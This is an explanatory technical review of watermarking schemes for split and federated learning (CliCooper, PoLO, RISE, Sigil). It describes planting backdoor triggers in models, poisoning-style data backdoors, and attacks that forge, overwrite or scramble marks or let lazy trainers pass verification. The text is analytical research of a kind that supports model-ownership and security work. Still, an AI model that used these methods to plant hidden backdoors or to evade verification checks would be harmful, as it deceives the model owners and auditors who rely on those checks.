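PriFFT and the schemes before it try to keep data or parameters secret, but they don't record who did the training. If several parties train separate parts of a model and nobody sees the whole, one of them could skip its work and still ask for payment, or claim a part that someone else trained. CliCooper and RISE use watermarks to settle such disputes.

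### Two kinds of watermark

A watermark is a secret pattern that an owner trains into a neural network and can later find again. A weight watermark is a string of bits hidden in the parameters. The owner picks some weights $w_j$ and a secret key of random numbers $k_{ij}$. Bit $i$ is 1 if

$$\sum_j k_{ij}\, w_j > 0$$

and 0 otherwise. During training, the owner adds a penalty to the error for every bit that comes out wrong. Suppose three weights are 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1, and the key for one bit is 1, 2 and −1. The sum is −0.3, so the bit is 0. If the owner wants a 1, the penalty might move the weights to 0.5, −0.1 and 0.1, which gives +0.2. An unmarked network matches about half the bits by luck, so a 99% match on 1,024 bits is strong evidence.

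A backdoor watermark is a backdoor that the owner plants with a secret trigger. The owner can check for it by querying the model.

Writing the first kind requires access to the weights, and planting the second requires control of the inputs and labels. In ordinary federated learning, either side can mark the complete model. But in SplitFed, the clients and the main server each hold only their own layers, so nobody can write a mark across the whole model or run a check that needs every layer.

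### CliCooper: one data owner and a chain of trainers

*Client-Cooperative Split Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CliCooper, which is designed for a data owner who has a weak computer and pays others for spare computing power. Each of these "trainers" runs a few consecutive layers of the model, and a trusted verifier decides whom to pay. Deng and colleagues assume that trainers may be curious or lazy but do not sabotage the model.

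1. The data owner replaces each real class with several made-up labels. For ten kinds of picture it might use 20 numbers in random order, two for each kind. It keeps the list that links them secret.
2. It adds altered copies of its records, so that each new label has enough examples.
3. It runs the records once through a small pretrained network. It shrinks each set of activations until their absolute values add up to at most $S$, then adds random noise of scale $2S/\varepsilon$ to every number.
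4. It sends the noisy activations to the first trainer and the made-up labels to the last, and can then go offline.
5. The trainers pass activations forward and gradients back until the model stops improving.
6. Each trainer in turn writes a weight watermark into its own layers.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 network scored 92.32% without any protection and 92.23% with full protection. On AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, a small language model scored 90.68% without protection and 90.94% with it. About 99% of the watermark bits were correct in every test.

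### How much the noise and the relabelling hide

The noise gives each set of activations $\varepsilon$-differential privacy. The data owner adds the noise only once, so further training reveals nothing more. However, each altered copy of a record gets its own noise, so a record with two copies in the training set has twice the privacy loss.

In one test, an attacker tried to rebuild CIFAR-10 pictures from the activations. Without noise, the rebuilt pictures had a similarity to the originals of 0.50, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity fell to 0.22 at $\varepsilon = 5$, the setting Deng and colleagues recommend, and to 0.03 at $\varepsilon = 2$, which reduced accuracy by up to 3%.

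That small loss of accuracy is puzzling. If ten classes are equally likely, nobody who sees only an activation with this guarantee can name its class correctly more often than

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + 9}$$

which is 45% at $\varepsilon = 2$. The ten-class models scored far higher, so the accuracy tests probably used activations without noise. If so, the guarantee covers the training records but not the inputs that people later submit to the finished model.

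The relabelling is meant to make the model useless to anyone without the secret list. Deng and colleagues tested an attack in which a thief queried the model, matched the made-up labels to real classes at random and trained a copy on the results. The copy was 13% accurate on CIFAR-10, little better than guessing. But a thief with a few dozen labelled photographs would not need to match the labels at random, because submitting several pictures of cats would show which made-up labels mean "cat".

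A trainer could also try to work out which made-up labels belong together by grouping similar activations. This failed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is where the 0% success rate in the paper's abstract comes from. But on AG News, with the small language model and the recommended noise, two of the three grouping methods recovered about 92% of the classes exactly.

### What the verifier checks

Trainers cannot choose their own watermarks. Trainer $i$ derives its bits and key from

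$$h_i = H(a_{i-1},\; i,\; \mu_i,\; \text{ID}_i)$$

where $a_{i-1}$ is the output of the previous trainer's layers, $\mu_i$ is a secret number assigned to trainer $i$, and $\text{ID}_i$ is its identity. $H$ is a hash function, which turns any data into a short code that changes completely if the data changes at all. The first trainer uses the data owner's noisy activations as $a_0$.

After training, the verifier collects everyone's layers and the noisy activations.

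1. It joins the layers and tests the complete model. If the accuracy is too low, it pays nobody.
2. It computes $h_1$ and works out which bits trainer 1's layers should contain, and where.
3. It reads those bits and rejects the model if too few match.
4. It runs the activations through trainer 1's layers to get $a_1$, then checks trainer 2 in the same way, and so on down the chain.

| False claim | Does the check catch it? |
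|---|---|
| A trainer submits layers that it marked before the job | Yes, because the right mark depends on the previous trainer's output |
| A trainer claims someone else's layers | Yes, because the mark depends on the trainer's identity and secret number |
| A trainer changes its layers after the next trainer has marked theirs | Yes, because the next mark no longer matches |
| A trainer does little or no training, then adds the correct mark | Only if the complete model becomes too inaccurate |

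The last case is a serious weakness in a system meant to prove work. Writing the mark took between 7 and 44 milliseconds in the tests, whereas training took at least six minutes. A trainer could leave its layers almost untouched, let the others compensate and still produce a valid mark. Deng and colleagues argue that nobody could substitute ready-made layers, because the relabelling hides the task. But this does not stop a trainer from doing less training.

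Honest trainers might also have trouble, because different processors can round the same calculation differently, and even a tiny difference in $a_{i-1}$ would change the whole hash. The published procedure has no step to prevent this.

The verifier, which can be the data owner, one of the trainers or an outsider, also ends up with every layer of the model. The split therefore keeps the model secret only from the other participants.

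### Forging and overwriting a mark

CliCooper adapts an earlier system, *PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), whose watermarks are more closely tied to the training work. *PoLO* divides one party's training into stages of about one to three passes over the data. A stage ends when 99% of its watermark bits are correct, and the next watermark comes from a hash of the weights at that point. This links the stages in a chain, and a long chain is evidence of long training.

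Checking the marks is much faster than repeating the training, which older proofs of training require, and it doesn't need the training data. For one network, checking every stage took 342 seconds, compared with 24,693 seconds for repeating the training.

Deng and colleagues also attacked PoLO in two ways. In the first, a rival with the training data fine-tuned all the weights to insert its own mark. In the second, a rival without data overwrote selected weights directly. Before the attacks, about 99% of the original bits were correct. The accuracy figures below are for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, which scored 89% before the attacks.

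| Attack | Original bits still correct | Accuracy afterwards | Time compared with honest training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 64% to 98% | 87% | 1.03 to 4.5 times as long |
| Direct overwriting | 91% to 99.8% | 48% | Under 6% |

Direct overwriting takes little compute but ruins the model. Fine-tuning preserves accuracy, and in four of 24 tests it reduced the match to the original mark below the 70% that PoLO requires, so the real owner's claim would have failed. The threshold seems too strict, since an unmarked network has less than a one in a hundred million chance of matching 63% of even the shortest mark, which is 512 bits.

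The rival's own mark was usually recovered with more than 95% accuracy, so the model carried two marks. Neither mark proves which came first, but a dated record of the original would help establish the order. Deng and colleagues count an attack as a failure if it costs as much as honest training, because they assume the rival wants to sell the model in a marketplace that checks ownership.

They did not repeat these attacks on CliCooper. They argue that outsiders can only query its finished model and so cannot alter the weights. However, the trainers and the verifier can alter them.

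### RISE: separate marks for the server and the clients

RISE, from *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), applies to SplitFed and gives the client and server sides each the kind of watermark they can make.

The server writes bits into the batch normalisation weights of its own layers. It treats each bit $b_i$ as +1 or −1 and adds the penalty

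$$\max(1 - b_i\, y_i,\; 0)$$

where $y_i$ is the sum that determines the bit. If the bit should be +1 and the sum is 0.3, the penalty is 0.7. It disappears only when the sum reaches 1, which leaves a margin so that small changes to the weights don't flip the bit.

Each client adds a private trigger to a small share of its pictures and relabels them as a class it chooses. Both halves of the model learn the trigger through ordinary training.

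To claim ownership of a suspect model, the server reads the bits from the model's later layers. A client instead mixes triggered pictures with ordinary ones and counts how often the model gives the chosen answer. In the published procedure, the client sends activations to the server, which returns the predictions, so a server that is the suspected thief could answer with a different model.

The next table shows results with ten clients, in per cent. The server's bits were 100% correct in every row.

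| Network and data | Accuracy without marks | Accuracy with marks | Client triggers that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 81.84 | 81.78 | 99.32 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 40.25 | 39.43 | 79.95 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 53.91 | 53.36 | 69.90 |
| DenseNet-121, Tiny-ImageNet | 47.51 | 44.04 | 97.15 |

The marks usually reduced accuracy by about a point or less, but by 3.5 points in the last row. With 50 clients on CIFAR-10, their triggers still worked 94% of the time, compared with 67% for FedIPR, an older federated method that Tang and colleagues adapted to split training.

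After 50 passes of fine-tuning, both kinds of mark still worked at least 99.8% of the time. Pruning left the server's mark intact and weakened the clients' marks, but it also lowered the model's accuracy. Storing the weights as eight-bit integers reduced the success rate of the clients' marks to 92% and the model's accuracy from 82% to 64%. The clients' marks still worked 99.6% of the time after Tang and colleagues tried to find the triggers and train them away. They did not try to overwrite the server's mark with a rival one.

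### Catching clients who do no work

A client can also use its trigger to prove that it took part in training. The client reveals the trigger and its target class, and the server tests them. In an experiment with three honest clients and two free riders, one free rider sent back the previous round's layers and passed close to 0% of the time. The other searched the model for a usable trigger and reached 18.53%.

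This proves only that a client trained on its triggered pictures, so a lazy client could probably pass by using just those pictures.

The clients' marks also conflict with defences against poisoning. SecureSplit and similar filters screen for this kind of planted pattern and might remove the marks. If a server lets the marks through, it has no obvious way to tell a watermark from a harmful backdoor.

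### Marking layers that the server cannot see

Under RISE, the server has no watermark of its own in the clients' layers, even though a client can copy them. *Server-Enforced Watermarking in U-Shaped Split Federated Learning* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) solves this with Sigil, in which the server adds a small extra gradient to the one it returns at the cut. Over many rounds, this trains the client's layers to produce activations that contain the server's secret bits. The owner can later check a suspect copy by running random noise through it.

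Even when the extra gradient was at most 1% as large as the real one, at least 99% of the bits were correct. Accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the unmarked model's. At a strength of 10%, all the bits survived a short fine-tuning and rounding the weights to four bits, and 94.6% survived the removal of 80% of the weights, which destroyed the model.

SplitOut, the check for dishonest gradients, raised no alarm at these strengths. This helps the model owner, but it is worrying for clients because a malicious server might use equally small gradients to train their layers for another purpose.

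A thief can defeat Sigil by reordering the neurons at the cut and reordering the next layer's inputs to match. This scrambles the bits without changing the model's answers. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In *PoLO*, Deng and colleagues argue that an auditor can reverse structural disguises by putting the network back into a standard form.

### Bad data and stolen copies

A valid mark does not show that the training data was clean. In CliCooper, the data owner could put a backdoor in the data, and the trainers would see only noisy activations and made-up labels. The verifier's accuracy test would probably miss the backdoor too.

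Watermarks also help only after a theft, and the owner must obtain the suspect copy's weights to read a weight watermark. A thief who offers the model only through an online service has no reason to hand over the weights. Someone who trains a new model on the original's answers never copies the marked weights. *PoLO* explicitly excludes this kind of copying from its protection, along with private sharing and sales in markets that do not check for watermarks.
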